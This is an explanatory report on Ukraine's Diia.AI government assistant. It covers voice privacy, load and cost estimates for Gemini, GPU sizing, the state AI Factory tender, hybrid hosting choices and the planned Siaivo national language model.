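Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation began working with ElevenLabs in September 2025, according to GovInsider's *Ukrainian residents can now speak to its government portal Diia.AI*. Their first joint product was a talking chatbot modelled on Fedorov. The ministry credited the company with the Diia portal's speech synthesis, which turns the assistant's written replies into sound.

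Turning the user's speech into text is a separate task, and the ministry has not said whose software does it. ElevenLabs is a plausible candidate, because it said in an announcement on its website that the Fedorov chatbot could recognise voice messages. The ministry has also not said whether recordings leave Ukraine or how long they are kept. It has confirmed that voice mode works only after the user turns it on in the settings, and that the portal saves the conversation as text.

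Officials describe the gateway as cleaning text, so a program must first transcribe the user's recording. If that program runs on Diia's servers, the recording can stay there and the transcript can go through the gateway like any typed message. If it runs in a company's cloud, the company receives the name, the tax number and everything else the user said before the gateway can clean the text.

The spoken reply raises a similar problem, which is easier to overlook. Diia puts the personal details back in before the assistant reads out someone's insurance record. Unless the speech synthesis runs inside Diia or skips those details, its supplier receives them, even if the gateway kept them from Google.

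A recording is also much harder to anonymise than a message. Software can replace a name in a message without changing the rest, but the speaker's voice is in every word of a recording. That voice can identify someone even if their name is never mentioned, and it often reveals their sex, approximate age and region. The recording may also include other people talking in the background. The portal's noise cancellation may remove some of them, but it keeps the speaker's voice because speech recognition depends on it. Software can disguise the voice, but heavy disguise makes the speech harder to recognise, and the speaker may still be identifiable if the disguise is light. The most reliable protection is to convert the speech to text on the user's phone or Diia's servers and then delete the recording.

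Borniakov wants people to be able to say "I want to sell my car" to the app. Spoken requests add another source of error, since the software may transcribe a number or a name incorrectly before Gemini interprets the request. For a sale, the user would need to see the car, the buyer and the price on the screen and confirm them by hand.

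## How much computing the assistant needs and who pays for it

Each message that the gateway passes to Gemini occupies Google's processors for a few seconds. Capacity that sits idle at night can't be saved for the day, so the ministry has to plan for its busiest minutes. That is why it was sizing servers for peak load when it met Google in May 2026.

Like new benefits, Diia's own notices can cause peaks in use. If Diia posts many traffic fines to the chat at once, the recipients will open it within minutes of each other.

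Demand has been hard to forecast even without such events. In the ministry's *Our goal is to launch AI in the Diia app* (2025), Ovcharenko said his team had expected 150,000 requests a month on the portal, but within weeks of the launch it was on track for 300,000. He expected an "enormous" load if even a quarter of users tried the assistant.

The load also depends on the length of each request. Gemini processes every token it receives and generates its reply one token at a time. It receives much more than the user typed, because Diia adds instructions, passages about services and probably the earlier part of the conversation. A long exchange about compensation for a damaged house can therefore take many times as much computing as a short request such as "I need a residence certificate".

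### From users to requests in progress

Engineers usually start sizing a service like this with a relation called Little's law:

**requests in progress = requests arriving per second × seconds each request takes**

It works for a café too. If two customers arrive every minute and each stays 20 minutes, there are 40 customers inside on average.

The ministry has not published its own calculation. The illustrative calculation below starts from the 3 million people who used the app agent in its first month.

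1. If each person sends 3.2 messages a month, the agent receives 9.6 million messages.
2. A 30-day month has about 2.6 million seconds, so 3.7 messages arrive per second on average.
3. If the peak is ten times the average, 37 arrive per second.
4. If each takes 5 seconds, about 185 are in progress at once.
5. If an answer is 300 tokens long, the model has to write about 11,100 tokens per second.

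The 5 seconds is the reply time razomua.media reported for the support consultant, a different product. The 300 tokens are a guess at the length of two short paragraphs.

The tenfold peak is also an assumption, but the portal's launch gives it some support. The assistant there received 19,344 messages on its first day, about 4.2 times the daily average for its first two weeks. If a tenth of that day's messages came in the busiest hour, traffic in that hour was about ten times the hourly average for the two weeks.

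A sudden event could still push traffic above the assumed peak. If Diia told a million people about a new payment and 5% of them wrote to the agent within ten minutes, it would receive 83 messages a second, more than twice that peak. Spreading the notices over a few hours would avoid most of this surge and be much cheaper than adding servers.

The message rate is the weakest input. It comes from the portal's first two weeks, when 20,000 people sent 64,000 messages, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine. Many of those people were trying out a novelty, and some were trying to break it. App users might send fewer messages, since one can be enough to order a certificate, or they might send more because the app is always in their pocket. The results change in proportion:

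| Messages per user per month | Basis for the rate | Messages per second at peak | Requests in progress | Tokens written per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One request and nothing else | 12 | 58 | 3,500 |
| 3.2 | Portal's first two weeks | 37 | 185 | 11,100 |
| 5.7 | Portal's 2 million messages from 350,000 people | 66 | 330 | 19,800 |
| 17 | Borniakov's 6 million requests from the same 350,000 people | 197 | 985 | 59,000 |

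The two highest rates are deliberately pessimistic because the table treats the portal's totals from more than eight months as monthly totals. The 6 million requests that dev.ua reported also include many attacks. Attacks that the filters stopped would have used the ministry's computing but not Gemini's. The ministry could replace all these guesses with figures from a month of the app's logs.

Little's law also shows why an overloaded service gets worse quickly. If replies slow from 5 seconds to 20, four times as many requests are in progress at the same arrival rate. Impatient users add to them by resending their questions.

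### What the load would cost at list prices

Google gives the ministry its tokens for free, so any bill calculated from list prices is hypothetical. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists Gemini 3.7 Flash at $0.75 per million tokens read and $3.75 per million written. These introductory prices double on 1 January 2027. Morph's *Gemini API Pricing (November 2026)* (2026) lists the same prices and the same increase for the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash.

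Google adds 10% when a customer keeps requests in a particular region instead of letting them go to any of its data centres. Diia's requests go through servers in the EU, so the estimates for Gemini 3.7 Flash include the extra 10%. They also assume that the model reads 3,000 tokens and writes 300 for each of the 9.6 million messages:

- **Gemini 3.7 Flash in 2026:** about $36,000 a month.
- **Gemini 3.7 Flash from January 2027:** about $71,000 a month, or $855,000 a year.
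- **Gemini 2.0 Flash, the portal's original model:** about $6,000 a month at its listed price.

The same conversations would therefore cost almost twelve times as much in 2027 as on the assistant's original model. The newer model is presumably better, but handling requests for residence certificates may not require a better one. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper "Lite" models, would cost about $13,000 a month for the same load.

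Several details of the price list could move the 2027 estimate a long way:

- Google charges for the reasoning a model writes before its answer. An extra 1,000 tokens of reasoning per message would raise the bill to about $150,000 a month.
- Input that Google has already processed and stored costs a tenth of the normal price. If 2,000 of the 3,000 tokens were the same instructions every time, the bill could fall to about $43,000.
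- Priority service, for requests that shouldn't have to wait at busy times, costs 1.8 times the standard rate. Using it for everything would cost about $128,000 a month.
- Google charges 1.5 times the base price for fine-tuned Gemini 3 models. Fedorov wrote that the portal's model had been through fine-tuning, and if the current one has too, the bill would be about $107,000.

Even the higher figures are modest for a national service. The basic 2027 estimate comes to about 2.4 cents per user per month. Google's earlier grants for AI in Diia and Mriia, worth more than $3.5 million, almost certainly weren't all Gemini credit for Diia, but if they had been, they would cover about four years of costs at that rate.

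The larger financial risk is that the assistant will do more for each person. An agent that arranges everything after a birth might call the model a dozen times, processing the conversation again at each step. At 17 messages per user, the 2027 bill would already be about $380,000 a month.

### A rough number of GPUs

Google charges by the token, whereas a state that runs an open model on its own machines has to buy enough GPUs to handle peak demand.

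Another state service, eDozvil, which helps officials check applications for veterinary licences, already runs Google's open model Gemma 3 27B on NVIDIA H100 GPUs in a Ukrainian data centre, according to dev.ua's *Google Deepmind told how LLM Gemma is used in Ukraine*. dev.ua did not report how many tokens per second each GPU handles, so the speeds below are assumptions.

If one H100 GPU can generate 1,000 tokens per second, shared among about 17 conversations, generating 11,100 tokens per second would take 12 GPUs.

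Reading the messages could take even more computing. At the peak, 37 messages of 3,000 tokens each arrive every second, which makes 111,000 tokens per second. A model with 27 billion weights does roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, or about 6 quadrillion operations per second. An H100 might sustain 0.4 quadrillion per second in practice, so reading would take another 15 GPUs.

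That makes 27 GPUs, or perhaps 35 with spares for breakdowns. Storing the repeated instructions, as in the price example, would reduce the 27 to about 17. At the highest message rate in the table, the assistant would need more than 140. Based on these rough figures, it probably needs tens of GPUs, or possibly a few hundred if people start using it heavily.

Most of those GPUs would be little used most of the time, because the average load is a tenth of the peak. This is a good argument for the hybrid plan. The state could buy enough GPUs for the steady load and pay an outside cloud provider to handle the bursts, if the provider has enough spare capacity.

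### What Google provides

Компьютерное Обозрение reported the cloud grant in May 2026. Kyslyi was probably describing the same support in July, when he told Marchandon and Lo Nostro that Google provided free tokens for the assistant and the state budget paid nothing for them. It is unclear whether the talks on additional resources had produced anything by July.

Neither the ministry nor Google has published the size of the cloud grant, its end date or its conditions. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it covers a fixed number of tokens or a period of time, or whether Google has promised any capacity at peak times. The ministry has not announced a contract or tender for paid Gemini capacity. A government presumably doesn't need a tender to accept a gift, so the absence of one isn't suspicious in itself.

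Even with free tokens, someone has to pay for the gateway, the filters, the connections to registers and the staff. British and Swiss aid programmes have paid for part of the development.

In August 2025, while discussing the national language model, Borniakov described the ministry's usual approach in NV's *Ukraine commits to hosting and maintaining its AI servers on domestic soil* (2025). He said a partner or donor may pay for the infrastructure at first. Once people depend on the service, the donor hands the infrastructure over and the government puts it on its balance sheet.

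That approach works for servers, but Google's grant consists of free tokens, so there is no equipment to hand over. When the tokens run out, the state will have a popular service to maintain and will have to find the money for it or switch to another model.

### The argument over free capacity

The case for accepting Google's offer is strong. Ukraine could open the assistant in wartime without first finding money for processors or waiting for them to arrive. It could also see how people used the service before buying anything. The original forecast for the portal was too low by half, and servers bought to match it would have been too small within weeks.

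The objections to free use are mostly about its later effects. While Gemini is free, the ministry has little reason to shorten its instructions or choose a cheaper model. Its staff also learn how Gemini behaves and adjust the assistant to it. The ministry planned to use Gemini in Mriia and Diia.Osvita as well, so changing suppliers could mean reworking several products. By the time Google asks for payment, millions of people may rely on the assistant, and the ministry would find it hard to refuse.

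AI companies often make very cheap introductory offers. Google offered US federal agencies its Gemini for Government package for 47 cents per agency for the first year, and OpenAI and Anthropic charged $1 for similar but more limited offers, according to PYMNTS's *Google Offers Gemini to Government Workers for 47 Cents*. Google may want to help Ukraine, but it would also have good commercial reasons to make the same offer to a government that isn't at war.

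The ministry's AI centre has acknowledged that relying on an outside model raises long-term questions about cost, capacity and sovereignty, according to Apolitical, which cited a European Commission profile.

Kyslyi says the ministry can replace the model. He called models "essentially a commodity" and Gemini an "interim" solution. Much of the design supports his claim. The gateway and the registers belong to Diia, and Kitsoft connected the services through an open standard that other models can use. The service descriptions are in documents that any model can read. Kyslyi also told Shevchenko that context is starting to matter more than the model.

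Google's schedule for retiring models has probably forced the ministry to change models once already. Google Cloud permanently deactivates retired versions of Gemini. Its documentation gave 1 June 2026 as the closing date for Gemini 2.0 Flash, less than three weeks after the app agent opened, according to *Gemini 2.0 flash discontinuation date*, a thread on Google's developer forum. The portal assistant kept working, so it must have moved to another model by then unless Google made an exception for Ukraine.

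This is encouraging, but moving from one Gemini model to the next is the easiest switch, and even that can be expensive. In another thread, *Extend EOL for Gemini Flash cost-effective models*, developers asked Google to keep the old Flash models running until it offered an equally cheap successor. If the ministry moved to another company's model, it would have to repeat its tests of the assistant's answers, choice of services and defences against attacks. The ministry could run a few thousand real, anonymised questions through Gemini and an open model and publish both sets of results, which would make the claim that the models are interchangeable much more convincing.

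Capacity may be a more serious problem than price. In 2026 Google limited Meta's use of Gemini because it didn't have enough computing power, according to InternetUA's *Попит на ШІ перевищив можливості Google* (2026), which cited the Financial Times. Meta, a paying customer, had to tell its employees to use fewer tokens. Google had agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for access to about 110,000 NVIDIA GPUs.

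Diia's needs are tiny by comparison, so Google could easily meet them if it chose to. But a customer that pays nothing has little leverage when capacity is short. In its talks on "special terms", the ministry may therefore benefit most from securing a written guarantee of peak capacity and a notice period before the free tokens end. The notice period would need to be long enough to test a replacement and find the GPUs to run it.

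## State servers or outside clouds

The ministry doesn't want to depend on Google's free capacity indefinitely. When it met Google in May 2026, it was testing hybrid hosting to decide how to split the assistant's load between state servers and outside clouds.

The ministry has published neither the results nor a description of the tests. The tests may have checked only whether the two sets of servers can pass data to each other reliably, or they may have compared an open model's answers with Gemini's. The comparison would be much more informative, because the state servers will most likely run an open model and nobody outside the ministry knows how well one performs in Diia.

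### Dividing the work

The ministry could divide requests by how personal they are. General questions, such as which documents a new business needs, would go to Gemini, and anything about a particular person's life would stay on a state server. Software inside Diia would have to sort the messages first. If it mistook a personal message for a general one, the message would go to Google, and only the gateway would be there to remove personal details.

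This rule could improve the advice as well as protect privacy. A model on a state server could read the whole message from the soldier's widow, so no software would have to rewrite it. The model could also access register data, which Gemini can't, and check a family's income against the limit for a benefit.

Dividing requests by difficulty would make better use of a small open model. That model can probably handle "I need a residence certificate", while Gemini would take the long conversations about compensation. Recognising hard questions in advance would be difficult. "Can I still use eRestore if I've sold the flat?" is short, but the answer may depend on several rules. The ministry would need a large set of questions with checked answers to find out where its model starts to fail.

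The two rules conflict for many of the most important requests. The widow's message should stay in Ukraine because it is very personal, but it should also go to the stronger model because it is hard. The ministry can satisfy both rules only if its own model is good at hard questions, in which case it needs Gemini much less.

A third option is overflow, in which state servers answer every message until they are full and the excess goes to a cloud. In the earlier estimate, the app agent receives 3.7 messages a second on average and 37 at the peak, and handling the peak would take about 27 GPUs. State servers that could handle 11 messages a second would need only about eight GPUs. They would be enough for most hours, and at the peak the cloud would take 26 of every 37 messages.

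Sending overflow to the cloud requires two models that behave alike, or users may get different answers depending on which one handles their question. The ministry would have to test both after every change to the instructions or the list of services. When a conversation moves to the cloud partway through, its earlier messages go with it, so the gateway would have to clean the whole history. The cloud company would also have to keep enough capacity free for bursts in demand.

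The ministry could also combine the rules by keeping personal requests on state servers and sending other requests to Google when those servers are full. This would be hardest just after a large missile attack, when thousands of people might ask about damaged homes at once and power cuts might have reduced the state's capacity. The ministry would have to decide beforehand whether those requests should wait or go to Google with personal details removed. Sending them is probably better because people with damaged homes need answers quickly, but the gateway would then have to reliably remove those details from the most personal messages Diia receives.

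### The AI Factory

The state's project to build its own AI capacity is called the AI Factory. Fedorov announced it in August 2025 as Ukraine's first big step in building the technical base for AI, according to dev.ua's *The Ministry of Digital Affairs is working on launching AI Factory*. The Diia assistant was to be its first service and the Mriia tutor its second, followed by services for defence, science and medicine.

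The state enterprise Diia, which develops the app, ran the tender and expected to pay UAH 227.5 million. Lan Tech won with a bid of UAH 225.9 million, or about $5.5 million at the time, as reported in dev.ua's *"Diya" will create a state-owned AI Factory for UAH 225 million*. The main criterion was the lowest price. Bidders also needed annual revenue of UAH 100 million and the highest level of partnership with a server manufacturer.

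The money bought two sets of equipment, which include GPU servers, liquid cooling, network switches, storage and licences for NVIDIA's AI software. The sets have four GPU servers in total, and the ministry said the number might eventually rise to 31, according to dev.ua's *State AI Factory*.

Those accounts don't give the number of GPUs. Ovcharenko said in March 2026 that the factory would use technology similar to NVIDIA's DGX B200, a server with eight GPUs. If each of the four servers has eight, the factory has 32. That is close to the earlier estimate of 35, including spares, for the app agent at its peak, and these GPUs would be newer and faster than the ones in that estimate. But the factory also has to run other services, and if the ministry wants to withstand the loss of either site, it can count on only half the GPUs.

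In July 2026 a former member of parliament alleged that officials had favoured the winning bidder. No law enforcement agency had confirmed the allegation and no charges had been publicly reported, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *Berezh stated that there may have been violations during the tender*.

#### The money and the doubts

A government commission had to approve the purchase. It met online on 26 August 2025, and the ministry published the minutes as *Протокол № 7 засідання комісії з питань розподілу (передачі) коштів* (2025).

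The money came from a National Bank account for cyber defence and digital infrastructure, where it had been unspent since 2023. An official told the commission that the state budget included no money for the capital costs. The price covered equipment, software and three years of technical support. The equipment would go to two water-cooled data centres in Ukraine, which are not named in the minutes, presumably for safety. The commission heard that two sets of equipment were necessary to reduce risk.

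Several members had doubts. Danylo Molchanov asked whether the state would gain in the long run from having its own cluster instead of using cloud services, and insisted on counting the running costs. Volodymyr Brusilovskyi said that the state often buys servers without allowing for their full maintenance cost, but he also worried that using cloud services would give data to large companies. Vitalii Nikitenko pointed out that the commission had turned down many earlier projects because it thought wartime was the wrong time to buy hardware.

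Officials replied that this purchase was different because the government had already made an AI assistant in Diia a priority, with a deadline at the end of 2026. The officials' reply explains why the commission could approve the project, but it leaves Molchanov's question about value unanswered, and the minutes contain no cost comparison with a cloud. Nineteen members voted in favour, and Brusilovskyi and Nikitenko abstained.

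#### The acceptance test

After installing the equipment, the supplier had to pass a practical test that included retraining Gemma 3 12B, one of Google's smaller open models, on up to 10 gigabytes of text. The system also had to handle the equivalent of 310,000 requests a day and respond within half a second in 95% of cases, dev.ua reported. The ministry has not published the test results.

The half-second limit probably applies to the start of an answer. Completing a 300-token answer in that time would require generating 600 tokens a second for a single user, much faster than anyone can read.

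The required load of 310,000 requests a day looked generous in August 2025, and it was about thirty times what the portal assistant received in the weeks after its launch. But it averages only 3.6 requests a second, almost exactly the average in the earlier estimate for the app agent. If the test spread its requests evenly over the day, passing it would show very little about whether the system could handle a peak ten times as high.

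#### From order to operation

The contract required delivery by 1 June 2026, and the commission heard that the project would be complete in the first half of the year. People in the data-centre business had warned dev.ua that suppliers of such equipment were struggling to meet demand. In March 2026, Ovcharenko expected the factory to open "later this year".

Ferchuk said on 28 October 2026 that the data centre had started working at the end of the summer. She called it "our small data centre" and said the ministry wanted to expand it, according to Finance.ua's *Мінцифри планує залучити інвесторів до будівництва ШІ-датацентру в Україні* (2026).

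The ministry's unsigned plan for carrying out the AI strategy, *Операційний план заходів з реалізації у 2026-2028 роках Стратегії розвитку штучного інтелекту* (2026), sets a much later deadline of December 2028 for putting the AI Factory into operation. That date may refer to a larger version, or to a formal commissioning that needs a government resolution. As of December 2026, a small installation is most likely running while the full project is unfinished. The ministry has not announced that any of Diia.AI's traffic has moved from Google to the AI Factory.

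The ministry next plans a competition for investors who would build a larger data centre in Ukraine, according to NV's *Ukraine's Digital Transformation Ministry to build major AI data center* (2026). Ferchuk gave no size, price or date.

The Ministry of Economy has a similar idea. In June 2026 it signed a memorandum with Kyivstar and its parent company, VEON, and Компьютерное Обозрение reported that they wanted to build a sovereign AI data centre. By August the ministry was preparing a project called AI Data Center, according to Главком's *Мінекономіки готує нові цифрові проєкти для бізнесу* (2026). It is unclear whether the two ministries are planning one building or two. Two buildings would compete for the same investors, electricity and engineers.

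### What NVIDIA provides

In November 2025, the digital ministry announced a partnership with NVIDIA, which designs most of the GPUs that AI companies use. NVIDIA agreed to provide access to its software and to computing for training models. Its engineers would also advise Ukrainian teams, run workshops and review their designs, according to dev.ua's *The Ministry of Digital Affairs, together with NVIDIA, is developing its own*. None of the published accounts mentions donated chips for the AI Factory, and the state bought its servers through the Lan Tech contract.

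The advice is probably worth having, because running a group of GPUs efficiently takes specialised skill, and a team doing it for the first time can easily waste much of their capacity. Fedorov called the partnership "a matter of national security and data protection", according to Scroll.media's *NVIDIA to Help Build Ukraine's LLM and AI Infrastructure*.

The first joint project was Diia AI LLM, a model specialised in Ukrainian law and public services. According to Digital State, a government website, all the AI in Diia was supposed to run on the model, including the assistant being developed for the mobile app. Six months later, the app assistant launched using Gemini.

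NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the project. In July 2026 it set out a framework for national AI strategies, summarised in *Nvidia pitches national AI factories for governments* (Tarre, 2026). The company recommends that countries train models on their own data and own their "AI factories", which use the kind of chips it sells. This advice may still be right for Ukraine, but a ministry choosing between state servers and a cloud should also seek advice from someone who doesn't sell either option.

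### Training in Poland

The ministry trains some of its models on foreign hardware. In March 2026 the Polish company Beyond.pl agreed to supply GPUs for training government models, including Diia AI LLM and the model for the courts. According to Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, the company would also help design secure data centres for the AI Factory and let the ministry's engineers practise on a DGX B200 before their own equipment was ready.

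Training a model abroad is easier than running it there. An interruption to training delays the project but doesn't stop a service, and engineers can resume from a saved copy of the model. Because training is temporary, the ministry can rent servers for it and then move the model's weights back to Ukraine.

The training data may be harder to send. Laws and descriptions of services are public, but the plans for Diia AI LLM also included typical requests from citizens, and court files contain a lot of private information. The ministry promised training "without the risk of data leakage", but no data centre can guarantee that. It hasn't published which data will go to Poland or how it will remove personal details from them.

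According to *AI Factory* (2026), an entry Ukraine submitted to the OECD's catalogue of AI policies, the aim of the AI Factory is to process all queries and data entering state AI systems exclusively within the country. Diia.AI's requests, however, currently go through servers elsewhere in Europe. The entry makes no exception for cleaned text, though the ministry could argue that nothing else leaves the country.

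### The July 2026 policy

On 7 July 2026 Kyslyi told Reuters that the ministry intends to favour models it can run on its own servers and limit its use of those that stay under the provider's control. Marchandon and Lo Nostro reported that the second group includes the main models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Gemini is also in that group, which is why Kyslyi called it an "interim" solution.

A model's country of origin doesn't matter under this policy, as long as the vendor lets Ukraine run it. Russia is presumably an unstated exception, because the AI Factory's planners had told the commission that its model would be free of Russian technological influence. Chinese open models, which currently dominate the open market, would qualify. Reuters reported on the same day that the Chinese authorities were considering restrictions on their best models. These could reduce the supply of new models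 but wouldn't disable copies that Ukraine had already downloaded.

Kyslyi said a recent US order against Anthropic had reinforced the policy. On 12 June 2026, the US government told the company to suspend access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone (AsiaOne, *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, 2026).

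*The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI models* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the dispute was over a way around the models' safeguards that let users search software for security weaknesses. Anthropic argued that the flaw was minor and that competing models had it too. In November the company announced newer versions of both models.

The order shows how quickly a government can cut off a remote model. It is weaker evidence that Diia will lose Gemini, because the US government was worried about the use of two very powerful models in hacking, whereas Diia needs a fast, cheap model that can explain how to register a business. But American customers also lost access, although the order wasn't aimed at them, so customers can lose a model because of a dispute that doesn't involve them.

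Officials also preferred state servers before the order. In August 2025 Borniakov told NV that the servers for the national language model and the government products built on it would be in Ukraine, as a matter of principle. The order later gave officials a good example to support this policy.

### The case for staying abroad

In 2022 Ukraine moved state data abroad. Parliament passed a law on cloud services a week before Russia's full-scale invasion, and in March the government allowed state bodies to keep registers and backups in foreign clouds during martial law. Amazon sent in portable storage devices to carry copies of the data out of the country. Microsoft later reported that one of Russia's early cruise missile attacks had targeted a government data centre. Moving critical AI systems back to Ukraine therefore looks odd, since it puts them within range of Russian missiles.

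A language model is easier to replace than a state register, so the comparison is less damaging than it seems. If a missile destroys the only copy of a property register, the records are lost. A model's weights are a file, and the ministry can keep copies in several countries. Losing the GPUs would be expensive and would interrupt the assistant, but people could still use Diia's ordinary menus. The chat histories do need backups elsewhere.

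Power cuts are a more routine problem, because Russia has repeatedly attacked the electricity grid since autumn 2022. A diesel generator can supply the present factory. A DGX B200 draws up to about 14 kilowatts, so four similar servers would need less than 60, plus cooling. The larger data centre that Ferchuk wants might need hundreds of times as much power, which would make generators a serious expense.

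The ministry proposes to protect the buildings. The draft plan calls for a network of protected data centres with guaranteed power and underground communication lines, and the state nuclear company Energoatom is among the bodies responsible. But by December 2028, the plan requires officials only to have set up a working group, chosen priority sites and assessed whether civil-defence shelters could house the equipment. Until the protected centres exist, the main protection is having equipment in two places.

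The government may also plan to keep state data abroad. Finance.ua's report on Ferchuk's announcement linked to a story whose headline said that Ukraine planned to create a data centre in another country for state data. Such a centre would fit well with servers at home if the state kept a working copy of the model there as well as backups.

#### The attack on the registers

On 19 December 2024 a cyberattack disabled registers run by Ukraine's Ministry of Justice, including those for property, companies and civil records such as births and marriages. Some services in Diia stopped working. Officials blamed Russia. A pro-Russian group claimed it had also erased backup copies on servers in Poland, but at least some copies must have survived, because the Justice Ministry restored the registers in stages over the following weeks.

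Critics of state hosting can point out that the state failed to protect systems more important than a chatbot. If the AI Factory stores people's full messages alongside data from the registers, it will be an attractive target for attackers. Google probably has more security engineers than the whole Ukrainian government, and it should currently receive only cleaned text.

But the attack is poor evidence about where to keep the servers. Hackers don't need to be near a server, and someone with an administrator's password can erase a foreign backup as easily as a local one. Copies that administrators can't alter remotely would help in either location, as would strict limits on who can control the machines. The attack also showed that the choice of AI model matters little when the registers are down. The assistant could still have explained how to get a certificate, but couldn't have issued one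 that needed a disabled register.

#### Idle machines and weaker models

The factory costs about $1.8 million a year if the state spreads the purchase price over the three years of support. This excludes electricity, staff and the data centres. At Google's list prices for 2027, the basic estimate for the app agent's Gemini bill was $855,000 a year, less than half as much. The state would also pay for its GPUs overnight, when almost nobody is using the assistant.

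The Gemini bill would match the factory's purchase cost if people sent about seven messages per user a month, instead of the 3.2 in the estimate. The factory can also run other services, and engineers can use quiet hours to train small models or process documents. Mykhailo Nestor, who directs digital product development at Kyivstar, told dev.ua that local servers would run chatbots at lower cost and with shorter delays. He didn't publish a calculation, and Kyivstar is the ministry's partner in building a model that could run on such servers.

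Renting can also be expensive. The state enterprise Diia expected to pay UAH 202.3 million for a private cloud with 42 servers and six GPUs in 2026, according to dev.ua's *"Diya" announced a tender for the purchase of clouds*. That one year of use would cost almost as much as the AI Factory. The two contracts aren't directly comparable because most of the rented equipment is for ordinary computing, but the commission should have received a better answer to Molchanov's question about the long-term value of owning a cluster.

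Kyslyi replies that open models are good enough for most tasks. He told Shevchenko that the largest closed models are too big for Ukrainian businesses to host. He said small open models such as Google's Gemma 4 already give decent answers, and improve when software connects them to the right sources. He also told Reuters that Gemma and France's Mistral models had matched models available only remotely on many performance tests.

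This is plausible for Diia, where most requests are probably simple. But general performance tests don't measure how well a model handles a confused question in Ukrainian about three overlapping benefits.

### What sovereignty would and wouldn't give Ukraine

For the ministry, "sovereign AI" means that the state owns the machines and models and doesn't depend on foreign clouds. The idea has support outside government. In June 2026 the ministry signed a memorandum with an alliance of digital companies and other market participants (*Мінцифри та DSUA розвиватимуть цифровий суверенітет України*, Компьютерное Обозрение, 2026).

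Even with its own servers, Ukraine would still depend on foreign suppliers. The GPUs come from an American company that relies on Asian factories, and some of the software needs licences. The US government controls exports of advanced chips as well as access to models. Under the draft plan, several ministries would monitor export rules and use diplomacy to keep Ukraine off restricted lists for AI hardware and software.

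A cut-off would disrupt the assistant sooner if it ran on an outside cloud than if it ran on state servers. If Google closed Ukraine's account, the assistant could stop within minutes. If the United States stopped selling chips to Ukraine, the chips already in use would keep working for years, though spare parts and expansion would become a problem. The government would have those years to respond, including by finding another supplier.

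Ukraine could also get much of this benefit without owning GPUs, by running an open model on rented machines in Poland or Germany. The provider could still switch the machines off, but Ukraine would keep the model and could move it to one of the many other companies that rent out GPUs. The machines would also be safer from missiles than machines in Ukraine. However, people's messages would still leave the country, including any personal data the gateway hadn't removed.

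| Risk | Google's cloud only | State servers only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier cut-off | The chat can stop at once | Existing machines keep working; new chips and licences remain a problem | Lower risk if state servers can handle essential requests alone |
| Data exposure | Google receives whatever the gateway misses | Google receives nothing; hackers have a richer target | Depends on correct sorting, and state servers still need defending |
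| Physical attack | Servers are outside the war zone | Adds missiles and power cuts | The cloud can take over if it has room |
| Peak load | Google has the capacity but hasn't publicly guaranteed it | Requests wait once the GPUs are full | The cloud takes the excess |
| Cost | Free for now, then rises with use | High fixed cost, even when idle | Fewer state GPUs, but two systems to test and maintain |

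The hybrid plan looks like the best of the three for Diia, mainly because its two halves tend to fail for different reasons. A missile strike on Ukraine wouldn't hit Google's servers in the EU, and a US order couldn't switch off a model already downloaded in Ukraine. But this only helps if each half can take over from the other. A state model that only handles income certificates would be a poor backup for Gemini, and a cloud without reserved capacity might not be able to take the extra traffic if a state data centre went down.

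Two measures in the draft plan could help. One is a list, due by December 2026, of the types of AI system that must be able to work offline. If the list includes Diia's assistant, Gemini alone won't be enough. The other is guidance on moving between models, including contract terms for ending a service, but it isn't due until November 2027, and the free tokens may not last that long. The ministry could test the assistant well before either deadline by disconnecting Gemini for an hour at night, when few people are using it, and seeing which requests the AI Factory can still answer.

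## The national language model built on Google's Gemma

The state can move the assistant from Gemini to its own servers only if it has a good enough model to run on them. The ministry and Kyivstar have been developing one, called Siaivo ("radiance"), since June 2025. They planned a first version for December 2025, but a year later the public still can't use it.

### Why build a Ukrainian model

Tsvok, then the ministry's Chief AI Officer, gave three reasons for building a national model in RBC-Ukraine's *AI with Ukrainian DNA*. He said foreign models don't understand Ukraine's language, history and terminology deeply enough. He wanted answers on subjects such as Crimea and the causes of the war to be free of bias against Ukraine. He also said a national model would be 2.5 to 3 times cheaper than foreign ones.

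Tsvok added that a model on state servers would keep data in the country. That is a good reason to run an open model in Ukraine, but an unmodified copy of Gemma would also keep the data there. The case for training a Ukrainian model therefore depends mainly on the quality of its answers and, if Tsvok is right, on its cost.

In Reuters' *Ukraine developing independent AI system with Google open technology, ministry says* (2025), Borniakov said that people from his hometown, Bolhrad, speak a blend of Ukrainian, Russian and Bulgarian that existing models handle poorly. Nestor of Kyivstar complained that the models mistranslated legal documents and invented answers. General models have improved since then, so the ministry would need to check these complaints against current ones.

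The argument about bias is harder to assess. Tsvok said Russia was trying to "poison" the models on the market, presumably by publishing false material that their makers will collect as training data. Careful selection of Ukrainian texts would help, but Siaivo starts from weights that Google trained on text it chose itself, not all of which the partners can inspect. A direct answer about who owns Crimea is probably easier to correct than an unstated assumption in an answer about something else.

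Tsvok planned to put the model into Diia.AI first and the Mriia tutor later. But when asked in August 2026 whether people would get Siaivo through the app or a separate interface, Ferchuk said she didn't think it would be connected with Diia, Економічна правда reported in *Мінцифри відкриє доступ до мовної моделі Сяйво у січні 2027*. A day earlier, InternetUA had listed Diia.AI among the services Siaivo would support.

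Ferchuk was probably talking about where people would try the first version, so the model could still be used inside Diia later. Another possible replacement for Gemini is Diia AI LLM, the model for law and public services that the ministry is developing with NVIDIA. It is unclear how the two projects are related, and no date has been published for either model to replace Gemini.

### Who does what

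Kyivstar develops the model, hires the team and pays for the work. Економічна правда reported that the ministry coordinates the outside experts, prepares data and sets the ethical rules. Google supplies Gemma and the computing power for the initial training, on GPUs outside Ukraine.

Kyivstar is paying for the model because public money goes mainly to defence during the war, according to Root-Nation's *Ukrainian LLM is coming*. The company will transfer the finished model to the state. In January 2026, Digital State UA's *Ukraine Moves Toward a Sovereign AI Model* reported that the project was using no budget money "at this stage", which leaves open who will pay for later stages.

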